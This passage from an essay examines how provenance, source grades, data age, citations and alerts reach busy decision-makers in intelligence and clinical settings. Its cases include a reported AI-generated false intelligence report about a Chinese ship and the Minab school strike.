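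A clinic's medication list has none of these advantages. Nobody expects updates at particular times, so a month without one could mean that the drugs are the same or that nobody recorded a change. Physical laws can't be used to predict when a cardiologist will stop a drug. Lists also go out of date at such different rates that a single rule for removing old data would often remove information that is still correct.

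The regular signal is easier for hospitals to adopt. A pharmacy's system could send the hospital a message every few minutes, even when no prescription has changed. The doctor's screen could then show either "No changes reported, pharmacy connected" or "Pharmacy connection lost at 09:10; later changes missing". The signal would reveal a broken connection within minutes, but not a source that nobody connected, such as the cardiologist's notes in Tang's case.

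## Helping analysts weigh the quality of a source

An air traffic controller can treat most tracks alike because they come from radars of known quality, but an intelligence analyst may have to combine reports about one ship from an intercepted phone call, a paid informer and a newspaper article. Many armed forces therefore grade each report before passing it on. The grade should help the reader weigh the report properly, which is the third of the four steps between seeing a label and acting on it.

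In experiments, officers and analysts use these grades but disagree about what they mean. They seem least consistent when a reliable source reports something unlikely, or an unreliable source reports something likely. The participants were filling in forms and surveys, so they probably had more time than an operator making a decision.

### A letter and a number

The best-known scheme, often called the Admiralty Code, began in British naval intelligence during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. Analysts grade the source with a letter and the information with a number. The table gives the US Army's wording from the 1970s, when the Army called the number grade "accuracy" instead of "credibility".

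| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

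The letter depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports proved true, and the number on how well the new report fits what else the grader knows. A probably true report from a fairly reliable source gets C2. Under the rules, graders must decide the letter and the number independently.

The grades F and 6 are easy to misread. They mean that the grader has no basis for a judgment, as with a new informer, but they come after the worst grades on their scales. A hurried reader could mistake an F6 report for a bad one.

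The grade also leaves out the age of the information. Suppose a trusted source watches a crew load a ship on Monday and other sources confirm it. The report is graded A1, and it still has that grade on Friday, after the crew has unloaded the ship. The reader needs the time of the observation as well as the grade.

### How graders use the scheme

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise from the 1960s in which fewer than half the reports carried grades. Of those grades, 74% were B2. Two graded reports picked at random would both have been B2 about 55% of the time (0.74 × 0.74), in which case the grades would not have helped anyone choose between them.

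In 87% of the graded reports, the letter and number matched, as in A1, B2 or C3. Some matching is reasonable, because reliable sources tell the truth more often. But graders may also have based the number on the letter. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) cites 1978 research suggesting that graders use a source's reliability as a clue to the credibility of its information, but not the other way round. Irwin and Mandel, who have criticised the scheme's vague criteria, suggest that B2 is also popular because it makes a report sound valuable without making the grader look overconfident.

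In a follow-up to the field exercise, officers on an intelligence course graded reports for which their school had a model answer. Their letter grades differed from the model answer about 15% of the time, and their number grades about 49%. A flow diagram that led them through simple questions did not help.

### What readers take the grades to mean

Samet then studied the readers, using 37 Army captains near the end of a military intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the grades in earlier work. For each of 100 pairs of reports with different grades, they chose the report more likely to be true. They also estimated the probability that a report with a given grade was true, and they repeated both tasks two weeks later. They could consult the Army manual as they worked. In a quiz before they reread it, they had filled in 64% of the words missing from the definitions of the grades.

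About a quarter of the captains treated the letter and the number as independent, as the manual intended. The rest expected the two to be correlated. The number influenced whether they thought a report was true much more than the letter did. This is unfortunate if the officers in the follow-up study were typical, because the number was the part they got "wrong" half the time.

The captains also differed widely in the probability they assigned to the same grade. Suppose one commander takes "probably true" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 85%, and both will act on anything above 75%. Given the same report, only the second would launch an operation, and neither would know that they had read it differently.

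Group averages can conceal this. Samet also describes a 1967 study in which people's average confidence in a source rated A equalled the sum of their confidence in sources rated C, D and E. Such averages help a programmer who has to convert the letters to numbers, but they don't predict how a particular commander will interpret an A.

Samet called individual captains relatively consistent in the numbers they gave, but Kelly and colleagues point to a less favourable comparison in his results. A captain who chose an A3 report over a C1 report should also have given A3 the higher probability. In about a third of such cases, the captain gave the two grades equal probabilities or reversed their order. Samet had already excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because their answers were incoherent, so the true rate may be higher.

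### When the source and the story conflict

A source's grade can conflict with the grade of its information, as when a trusted agent reports something that contradicts everything else the analyst knows (A5), or a known liar reports something that other sources confirm (E1). Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) asked analysts to judge twice how likely graded information was to be accurate. According to Kelly and colleagues, the analysts' two answers agreed better when the grades matched, as in A1 and E5, than when they conflicted.

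Three of the researchers behind that experiment also worked on Kelly's paper, which acknowledges that the earlier work used small samples and a measure of consistency that tended to show smaller errors for extreme answers. Matching grades usually produce extreme answers, so some of the difference may come from the measure. However, research outside intelligence fits the finding. In a 1966 experiment, people used both clues when the two agreed but only one when they conflicted. Shoppers who see one good sign and one bad sign about a product tend to focus on the bad one.

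Mandel and Irwin's group found no evidence that analysts gave the number more weight than the letter, but the captains in Samet's study clearly did. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the captains were estimating how likely an event was, while the analysts were judging the information itself. A designer can't assume that either result will hold for a new task.

Designers also can't assume that professionals know the code. Of the 74 Canadian and British analysts in Kelly's experiment, 62% said they were familiar with the two scales. A screen that shows only "A5" needs at least a legend for analysts who don't know them.

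It would be better to explain the conflict in words, for example "Trusted agent, but satellite images show the dock empty". This takes longer to read than a two-character grade, but few reports would need it if conflicting grades are as rare as in the Army exercise, where the letter and number didn't match in about one graded report in eight.

Samet proposed replacing both grades with one number, the probability that the report is true, based on all available information, including the source's record. A hurried reader would no longer have to combine a letter with a number, and "80%" leaves less room for interpretation than "probably true". But someone would still have to work out the probability, and a grader who can't choose reliably between "probably" and "possibly" may do no better with percentages. A single number also doesn't show where the report came from, which readers need to know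 when they receive a second report of the same thing.

### Counting one origin twice

The top credibility grade is "confirmed by other sources". Samet asked how much weight this grade deserves when a few sources confirm one another by repeating the same improbable story. That depends on whether each source learned the story independently.

The strength of a report is the number of times likelier someone would be to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. To update on the report, an analyst multiplies the odds by that number:

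new odds = old odds × strength of the report

Suppose an analyst thinks the odds are even (1 to 1) that a ship is carrying weapons parts. She then receives a report that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second report of the same strength from an independent source would raise them to 16 to 1, or 94%.

But if the second report is the first one rewritten by another agency, it adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 80%. An analyst who doesn't know this will raise it to 94%. She will think her chance of being wrong is 6% when it is 20%. A commander who requires 90% certainty would act on her figure but not on the correct one. Another copy would raise her figure to 98%.

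Often the analyst can't tell whether a report is a copy. Suppose that each source would make the report with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false, and that there is a chance c that the second source only repeats the first. The strength of the second report is then

(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c))

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Strength of the second report | Probability that the claim is true |
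|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 94% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 89% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 86% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 83% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 80% |

Even a 25% chance of copying cuts the strength of the second report almost in half. If the analyst knows nothing about where that report came from, she should give it much less weight than its wording suggests.

Hammond, in *Meta-Uncertainty and Its Implications for Military Communications*, makes this point more generally. Someone who receives information without an explanation is uncertain about what it means as well as whether it is true. He modelled two military scenarios, without testing people, and found that this extra uncertainty can lead to worse decisions. He suggests assigning a probability to each possible interpretation, as the table does for copying. An operator with a minute to act will not do this by hand, but software could if each report came with a provenance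 record linking it to its origin.

#### Double counting within a grade

A reader can make the same mistake with one report. If a grader marks a story "probably true" only because it came from a usually reliable source, the letter and the number are both based on the source's record. A reader who treats them as separate evidence counts that record twice and could again end up at 94% instead of 80%.

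Three-quarters of Samet's captains expected the letter and the number to go together, contrary to the manual. If graders often derive the number from the letter, these captains understood how people really assign grades and were right to give the letter little extra weight. The other quarter, who followed the manual, risked counting the source's quality twice. The manual could have prevented this by requiring graders to state whether the number already took the source into account.

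### Citations that readers can follow

Intelligence Community Directive 206 is the US intelligence agencies' standard for naming and grading sources. According to pangearesearch's *Show Your Work*, the 2015 directive aims to make analysis more credible and transparent and to help readers judge the quality and range of the sources behind it. It also requires enough detail for readers to retrieve the originals. A companion directive, ICD 203, directs analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and to separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements.

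Citations let readers judge a source for themselves instead of relying on someone else's grade. They can also reveal double counting. If two reports graded B2 both cite the same intercepted call, a reader can see that they amount to one piece of evidence rather than two.

Citations, however, take time to check. A reader can take in "B2" at a glance, but may need several minutes to open an original document and find the relevant passage, and may not have clearance to see it. Someone else therefore has to follow the citations before the report reaches a commander who has only minutes. That person could put the result in one line at the top, such as "Both reports rest on one intercepted call, 3 May". No experiment described here tested whether commanders would use such a line.

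### Qualifiers that never reach the screen

Grades and citations can't help analysts if the software drops them. Pfautz, Bisantz, Roth and their co-authors looked for such losses in military intelligence, small-unit manoeuvres, sensor management, weather planning and firefighting. They asked experts to recall hard decisions from their own work and took them through invented scenarios with sparse or conflicting reports. The researchers concluded that command systems too often failed to process critical meta-information, displayed it badly or left it out.

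This is expert testimony, and the paper doesn't give the number of experts or systems, so it can't show how common the failures were. The researchers were also designing decision aids for these fields, which gave them close knowledge of the work but perhaps also a reason to find gaps that new software could fill.

The 2005 study *The Impact of Meta-Information on Decision-Making in Intelligence Operations* separates the qualifiers a system stores, which it calls meta-data, from what those qualifiers mean for a decision. For example, a system may store that a soldier reported his position at 14:00. A commander planning a move at 16:00 needs to know whether that position is too old to rely on.

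Their list of useful qualifiers includes whether the source observed something directly or derived it, what processing took place in between, and whether an expected report is missing. A letter grade for reliability covers none of these explicitly.

Pfautz and colleagues recommend concentrating qualifiers on close calls and high-risk decisions, since qualifiers on everything would overload people. Users could call up the qualifiers they want, but Pfautz and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which a well-designed display of everything was more efficient than one that users controlled. The two points are compatible if the software determines when to show more, so that a busy operator doesn't have to ask.

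Even a written qualifier can fail to reach the people making a decision. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note identifying one target as a school, a failure central to the Minab case.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

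In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) describes how the mistake entered the report. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst went back to AI to write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the result circulated within the military.

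#### What its readers could see

The report was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and commanders treated it as accurate. Schuler also thinks the format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Neither account mentions a source grade, a citation or a notice about AI, so it is unclear whether the report had no such label or had one that readers missed. Investigators had to dig to learn that AI had produced the report, so any notice about AI can't have been prominent.

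The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A chatbot's answer pasted into an email would have been recognizable as one. The standard format removed that clue and made the answer look more thoroughly checked than it was.

#### How officials found the error

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's account of a boarding operation that the US military called off. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper into the report" and found that AI had generated it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but this appears to be a misreading of CNN's sentence, which identifies the analyst as the person who put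 the report together.

Nobody has explained publicly what made the officials look again. The case would be evidence for labels if a label prompted them, or for a compulsory check if they routinely re-examine the intelligence before any boarding. The whole account depends on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

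#### Whether a grade or a citation would have helped

A NATO grade might have made things worse. The scheme grades a source and its information, but here the error arose when the chatbot drew a conclusion from them. A grader who treated the signals intelligence as the source might well have given the report a B. The public information could then have looked like confirmation, although the false claim about the cargo came from the chatbot. A grader who treated the chatbot as the source would have had to choose F unless someone had recorded how often its earlier answers were right.

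Citations would have worked better if someone had used them. A reader could have opened the manifest and the intercepts, looked for the nuclear components, and asked where the claim came from. The officials did something similar only when the operation was about to begin.

A commander with less time needs to see the weak step without opening anything. A line beside the claim could read "Cargo identified by a chatbot; nobody has checked this against the manifest". To show that line, the software would have to record the chatbot's part in the analysis and keep the record when the analyst reformatted the text. At the time of CNN's report, the US military had no single standard for verifying AI output, and different units used different tools and safety procedures.

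## Deciding when to interrupt: alerts and source links in clinical systems

Officials had to investigate to learn that AI had produced the report about the Chinese ship. Hospital software can put a statement's source one click away, show it on the screen, or interrupt the doctor with an alert. Hospitals log what their staff open and dismiss, so their records are some of the best evidence on how busy people respond to each of these methods.

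Doctors open few source links. When they read a source that seems to support an answer, they are more likely to accept the answer, even if it is wrong. They look at explanations shown beside AI advice, but there is little evidence that this helps them reject bad advice. Alerts get their attention, but they dismiss most of them, often with good reason. Only a few of these results involve the age of data, and the rest concern citations, explanations or alerts in general.

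### How often clinicians open a link

A link takes almost no space or time until someone opens it. But doctors open a link only if they already have a reason to, and a list that looks complete doesn't give them one.

Older studies counted how often staff opened a patient's records from other clinics. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a 2017 review, describes a study of 12 emergency departments and nine clinics around Memphis, where staff opened these records in 6.8% of encounters. Several other US studies found rates above 20%. Rates were low in England and Scotland, perhaps partly because doctors there had to switch between two systems.

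Time pressure made staff less likely to check outside records. In *Use of a health information exchange system*, a 2011 study of emergency care for children, the odds of routine use of these records were lower on days with more patients than average and higher for patients with more diagnoses, whose records had more to find.

Many record systems also have an "infobutton", which opens reference material about the drug or disease on the screen. According to *Usability and Acceptance of the Librarian Infobutton Tailoring Environment*, clinicians have about one question for every two patients, and more than 60% of these questions go unanswered. These figures show a need for the button, but they don't show whether busy clinicians use it.

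The most detailed recent count of how often physicians open source links comes from Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026), in *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*. They gave 29 physicians summaries of three complicated patients, with links to the underlying notes. The patients' full records ran to between 997 and 3,050 pages. The physicians spent an average of 24 minutes on each patient and opened 2.9 notes through the links, about one every eight minutes. They opened 8.3 notes from an ordinary list.

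Link use fell from 5.8 for the first patient to 2.0 for the second and 0.9 for the third, whose record was the longest. Everyone saw the patients in the same order, so the physicians may have grown tired, come to trust the summaries, or found the later cases easier. A physician had written most of the summaries, and there was no time limit. Someone with only a minute would probably open fewer links, though doubts about an AI summary might lead them to open more.

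Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) tested AI summaries in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients, with a summary for half of the patients. Each summary listed its source notes at the bottom. With a summary, the physicians relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. They did so for 82.7% of questions about heart procedures but only 51.7% of those about doses of diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. The physicians may have been more careful about doses because, unlike past procedures, doses change often and the data can go stale. The summaries may also have covered doses badly.

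Many more doctors now have such links. Scout, an AI system at Duke University's hospitals, answers questions about a patient's record and attaches a citation to every claim. Selecting a citation opens the original passage. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users in 11 months, but not how often users opened citations. Duke logs every response with its citations, so it could easily count how many are opened too, which would help show whether users check the answers.

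### Whether links help to catch errors

NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note to guard against automation bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. The links only help if clinicians notice errors they would otherwise have missed, and most studies have not measured this.

In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested a screen on which clicking any sentence of a summary opens the source note and highlights the matching sentence. The 46 clinicians rated its usability 86 out of 100 on average and said it made the summary easier to trust. The paper, written partly by staff of the company Abstractive Health, does not report how many times clinicians clicked or how many errors they found.

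The software matches each summary sentence to the source sentence most similar in meaning, and classes the pair as "verified" if the similarity score is at least 0.70. But such scores can also be high for sentences that contradict each other, such as "She takes metoprolol" and "She no longer takes metoprolol". Readers who rely on the "verified" category won't see the contradiction unless they open the link.

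There is some evidence that links help people understand a record. In a small usability study, *Traceable Text* (2024) found that linking phrases in a summary to the source text helped readers answer questions about patients. In Verma and colleagues' experiment, physicians were no more accurate with a summary (86.7% of answers right) than without one (88.1%), but this comparison can't isolate the effect of the links.

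The same limit applies to *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues), in which 20 doctors, nurses and other staff each completed ten cases, half with Scout and half with the ordinary record. Scout cut the typical time from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes, and senior physicians who did not know which cases had used it found the work about as accurate. But the staff rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout. Citations may make people more confident in a summary, but still less confident than if they had searched the record themselves.

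#### Links to outdated notes

The Scout trial also produced one of the few findings about old data. Reviewers checked 187 claims Scout made about five patients and found six without proper support. Two were true but lacked a suitable citation. The main problems with the other four were symptoms listed in the wrong category and outdated information that a newer document contradicted.

A source link alone doesn't show that information is outdated. It opens a real note that contains the aid's statement, so a hurried reader will conclude that the statement is correct. The reader also needs to see the note's date and whether a newer note exists. Copying makes outdated information harder to spot, because a recent note may contain old text.

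Some errors are hard to spot even when the reader has the right note open. Duke's clinicians found that Scout sometimes misread written descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. According to Yeh and colleagues, the results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke changed the instructions so that Scout copies doses word for word and never calculates them, which removes the error instead of relying on readers to catch it.

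#### Missing information has no link

In Tang's case, the harm came from two changes missing from the drug list. A link on every drug would have led the doctor to the source of the old entry, not to the cardiologist's plan.

Omissions are common in AI summaries. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries. The comments mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. The true difference may be larger, because missing information is harder to notice than wrong information. The tool used a 2023 model that could read only a few notes at once, so newer systems may omit less.

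*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which physicians who checked notes without seeing the source caught only about a quarter to a third of the deliberate omissions. Designers could help by listing what a summary left out, for example "3 newer notes not included, latest from cardiology, 10 March".

### When a citation supports a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided the problem of unopened links by requiring doctors to assess every source. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then gave their final answer.

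Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table shows how their behaviour varied by whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA.

| Situation | Desirable response | Citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Adopt CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
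| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on a supporting citation was sensible. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them judged that the citation supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time when most did not. But about one in 14 supported answers was still wrong, and the citations made those errors more convincing.

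The experiment had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show that the citations caused the change. Physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have rated its sources higher, despite instructions to rate the two separately. The bottom row is also based on only 48 decisions.

The questions were about medical knowledge, not about whether a patient's data were current, but an outdated note can also support a wrong answer. If the finding carries over, a doctor who opens the note behind an old drug list may be more certain of the list than one who never opened it. A linked source should therefore show its date at the top, before the supporting passage.

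### Explanations that are always on the screen

Information already on the screen doesn't depend on anyone's decision to open it. Eye-tracking can show whether people look at it.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded the gaze of 19 intensive care physicians in a room with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation, either safe or deliberately unsafe, and could change their doses. The recommendation came with four explanations, including similar past cases and the patient data that had influenced it most.

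The eye-trackers counted fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one spot.

| Part of the display | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Each explanation, on average | 75 | 94 |

Physicians looked at the explanations three to six times as much as the explanations' size on the screen would predict. When the advice was unsafe, they looked more at the screen as a whole, but nearly all of the clear increase went to the recommendation. Attention to the explanations also rose, but this could be chance, and the study was too small to rule out a real effect. The physicians seem to have recognised odd advice from their own knowledge of the patient and then focused on the advice rather than the reasons for it.

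The final doses of the blood pressure drug were much further from the unsafe advice than from the safe advice, but there was little difference for fluid. Nobody saw the advice without explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations contributed to either result.

The physicians on average rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings were unrelated to how much they looked at each one.

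Later work has focused more on whether an explanation leads people back to the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 study of AI advice on chest X-rays, reports that explanations readers can verify help them check the original image. Such an explanation gives the reader somewhere to look, whereas a list of influential data only describes how the system reached its answer. A date is more like a verifiable explanation if the doctor can open a newer record from it.

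#### Flags on doubtful sentences

A display can also mark where errors are likely. *CARE* (2026) describes software that flags doubtful sentences in a medical summary and important sentences missing from it. Three clinicians, who were also co-authors, edited summaries with and without the flags. They fixed 56% of the invented sentences when they had the flags and 47% when they did not.

The result for omissions is more puzzling, because flags pointed out more of them but apparently did not lead clinicians to repair more. Without flags, the clinicians found 50% of the important missing sentences. With flags, they and the software together identified 79%. But according to an automated check of 70 edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without flags. This evidence is only suggestive, since the study had three readers and used an AI model as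 the judge.

#### Which screen the doctor is on

Information that is "always on screen" is visible only while the doctor has that screen open. The physicians in Emén and colleagues' study spent an average of 74 seconds on the medication list, about 5% of their time. If the list's date appeared only there, they could not see it for the other 23 minutes. The physicians also tended to open the first pages in menu order. A designer who wants doctors to see a date early should put it on the opening summary and repeat it on the screen where they order drugs.

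### Alerts that interrupt

An interruptive alert blocks the doctor's work until she responds. Overriding it means dismissing it and carrying on. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, reports override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%.

The review also describes a large hospital where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later classed 92% of these alerts as clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per admission that mattered. A doctor who read all 48 and dismissed only the 44 insignificant ones would have an override rate of 92%, higher than the median, without making a mistake. Dismissing 44 at random would produce the same rate, but the doctor would probably miss three or all four of the important alerts.

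Telling these doctors apart requires judging each override against the patient's record. The hospital's figure covers the alerts, not the doctors' responses, so it puts a rough limit on how many overrides could have been appropriate but doesn't show how many were.

#### Fewer and better-aimed alerts

The hospital replaced its alerts with a more selective set. The number of alerts fell by 75%, to about 12 per admission, and doctors accepted them more readily. If the new set kept all four important alerts, one in three was worth reading, compared with one in twelve before. This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

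Alerts aimed at a few patients can have higher acceptance rates than usual. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts for patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. The yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign that doctors were tiring of the alerts.

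Doctors accepted only 40% of alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, compared with 96% of the rest (calculated from the study's figures). They probably reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug was at less risk. Emergency doctors accepted 72 of 75 alerts, so working in a hurry doesn't always lead doctors to dismiss them. Switching to another painkiller takes seconds, and many of their patients may not have taken the drug before. The study had no comparison group with less selective alerts, so it can't show how much the targeting helped.

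The force of an alert matters too. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports figures from a specialist hospital whose software has three levels of alert.

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |

Pharmacists reserved the higher levels for more serious problems, so the prescriptions themselves account for part of the difference. Even so, 517 intercepted prescriptions from 52,146 reminders is a low yield. Mandatory alerts work more like hard stops, which have been tested in separate trials and carry their own risks.

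#### Overrides that lead to fresh data

One alert study comes close to addressing old data. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert that advised doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) and had to choose a reason. The most common reason, chosen in 283 cases, was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement.

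Those doctors doubted the reading behind the alert and decided to get a new one, which is re-verification. An ordinary count would class all 283 overrides as failures. Some doctors may have picked that reason only to close the window easily, so a hospital should check whether a new reading followed. An alert based on a measurement could also offer "Measure again" as a proper response instead of listing it as a reason for refusing.

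#### Alerts based on old data

Stale data can mislead the person reading it and can also trigger false alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses statements that a patient tolerates a drug to look for false allergy alerts. Some of the allergy entries behind these alerts are probably stale, such as a childhood reaction to a drug that the patient has since taken safely. Keeping the allergy list current would also reduce alert fatigue.

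*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes two alerts meant to make doctors verify a patient's home drugs on admission. Both had a sound purpose, but one appeared too early, when a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished checking it. The other appeared to the wrong person, when a doctor in an outpatient clinic opened the record. When an alert about old data appears, and to whom, should depend on who is due to check the data and whether that person has already started.

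### The US rule on source attributes

ONC, the US federal office that certifies health record software, issued a rule called HTI-1 intended to make information about predictive tools available to doctors. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

Under HTI-1, developers who supply a predictive tool with certified software must make its "source attributes" available to users. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these include who developed and funded the tool, when they released and revised it, what it is for, when not to use it, and what data they trained and tested it on. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to comply. They may show the information directly, let users drill down to it, or link to it, so they could comply even if users never open the page.

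The dates in the source attributes refer to the tool and not to the patient's data. This list would therefore not show whether a program revised last month had calculated a dose from a weight recorded two years ago.

ONC has proposed dropping the requirement. Its HTI-5 rule would "fully remove" what it calls the AI model card requirements, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the change to the decision support criterion as taking effect with the final rule, so the requirement remains until then.

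The law firm Reed Smith reports in *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, along with the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal.

Neither position is based on usage data, since none of the studies described here measured how often clinicians open source attributes or whether they prescribe differently afterwards. The low use of other links suggests that few clinicians would open them during a busy shift. But the lack of evidence doesn't show that source attributes are useless, and they may be more useful away from the bedside. They are the same for every patient, so a hospital committee can read them once before buying the tool, and then switch it off for patients it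 doesn't suit.

### Choosing among the three forms

A designer can compare the forms by estimating what each one saves and costs. Let p be the chance that old data would lead to a wrong decision in a given case, and h the loss from that decision, expressed in seconds of staff time. Let a be the share of such cases in which the display leads the operator to correct the decision, and t the average time that the display takes per case. The display is worth

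p × a × h − t

Suppose a wrong decision adds 6,000 seconds (100 minutes) of work. The other figures in the table are also invented, though their order follows the evidence above.

| Form | Share corrected (a) | Time per case (t) | Value per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 5% | 0.3 s | 300p − 0.3 |
| Always on screen | 20% | 3 s | 1,200p − 3 |
| Interruption | 50% | 15 s | 3,000p − 15 |

With these figures, a link is best when fewer than about 1 case in 330 would go wrong, an interruption is best above 1 in 150, and printing the information on the screen is best in between. If alert fatigue halves the share of errors that an interruption corrects, from 50% to 25%, interrupting is worthwhile only above 1 case in 25. A designer who adds a marginal alert therefore has to count how much it weakens the other alerts, which a calculation for a single alert leaves out.

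Even when the possible harm is serious, it is better to raise p by interrupting only when there is a specific sign that the data have changed. Serious harm raises h, which seems to justify interrupting for much smaller risks, but a hospital that did this for every dangerous drug would have 48 alerts per admission.

The evidence also suggests some conditions that the formula leaves out:

| Form | Use it when | Avoid it when |
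|---|---|---|
| Link | The operator has time and may want to inspect the evidence for a particular statement | The main risk is missing or outdated information, which the operator has no reason to suspect |
| Always on screen | The age or source differs between items and affects how much weight they deserve | It is the same in every case, or the operator decides on a different screen |
| Interruption | The decision depends on data that have probably changed, and the operator can get newer data from the alert | Most of the alerts would be false, or someone else is already checking the data |

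All three could work together for the drug list in the opening example. The order screen would show "Last checked with the patient 1 March" beside the list, with a link from each drug to the note it came from. Software would search newer notes for the drugs on the list. If the doctor ordered the drug that the cardiologist had stopped, an alert would show his sentence of 10 March and let her open the note or the pharmacy record. She would see no alert for the other drugs.

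No trial described here tested this combination, and it depends on the hospital's software being able to read the cardiologist's notes.

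## Deciding when old data should block an action

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US military records still listed the building as part of the naval base next door. Anonymous sources told CNN that the target database contained warnings that such records were years out of date, and that senior commanders approved the targets anyway.

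If the sources are right, commanders saw and understood the warning but went ahead without checking, so a bigger or clearer warning would probably have changed little. Designers can instead make it harder to go ahead, or add a hard stop that blocks the action until someone makes a new observation. In a hospital trial, a similar stop prevented many dangerous orders but also delayed treatment that some patients needed immediately. The right choice depends on how likely the data are to be stale, how much time and effort a check takes, and what happens to the cases nobody has time to check.

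### What is known about the strike

Satellite images show that the record was wrong. The school's site was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. According to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the site had separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.

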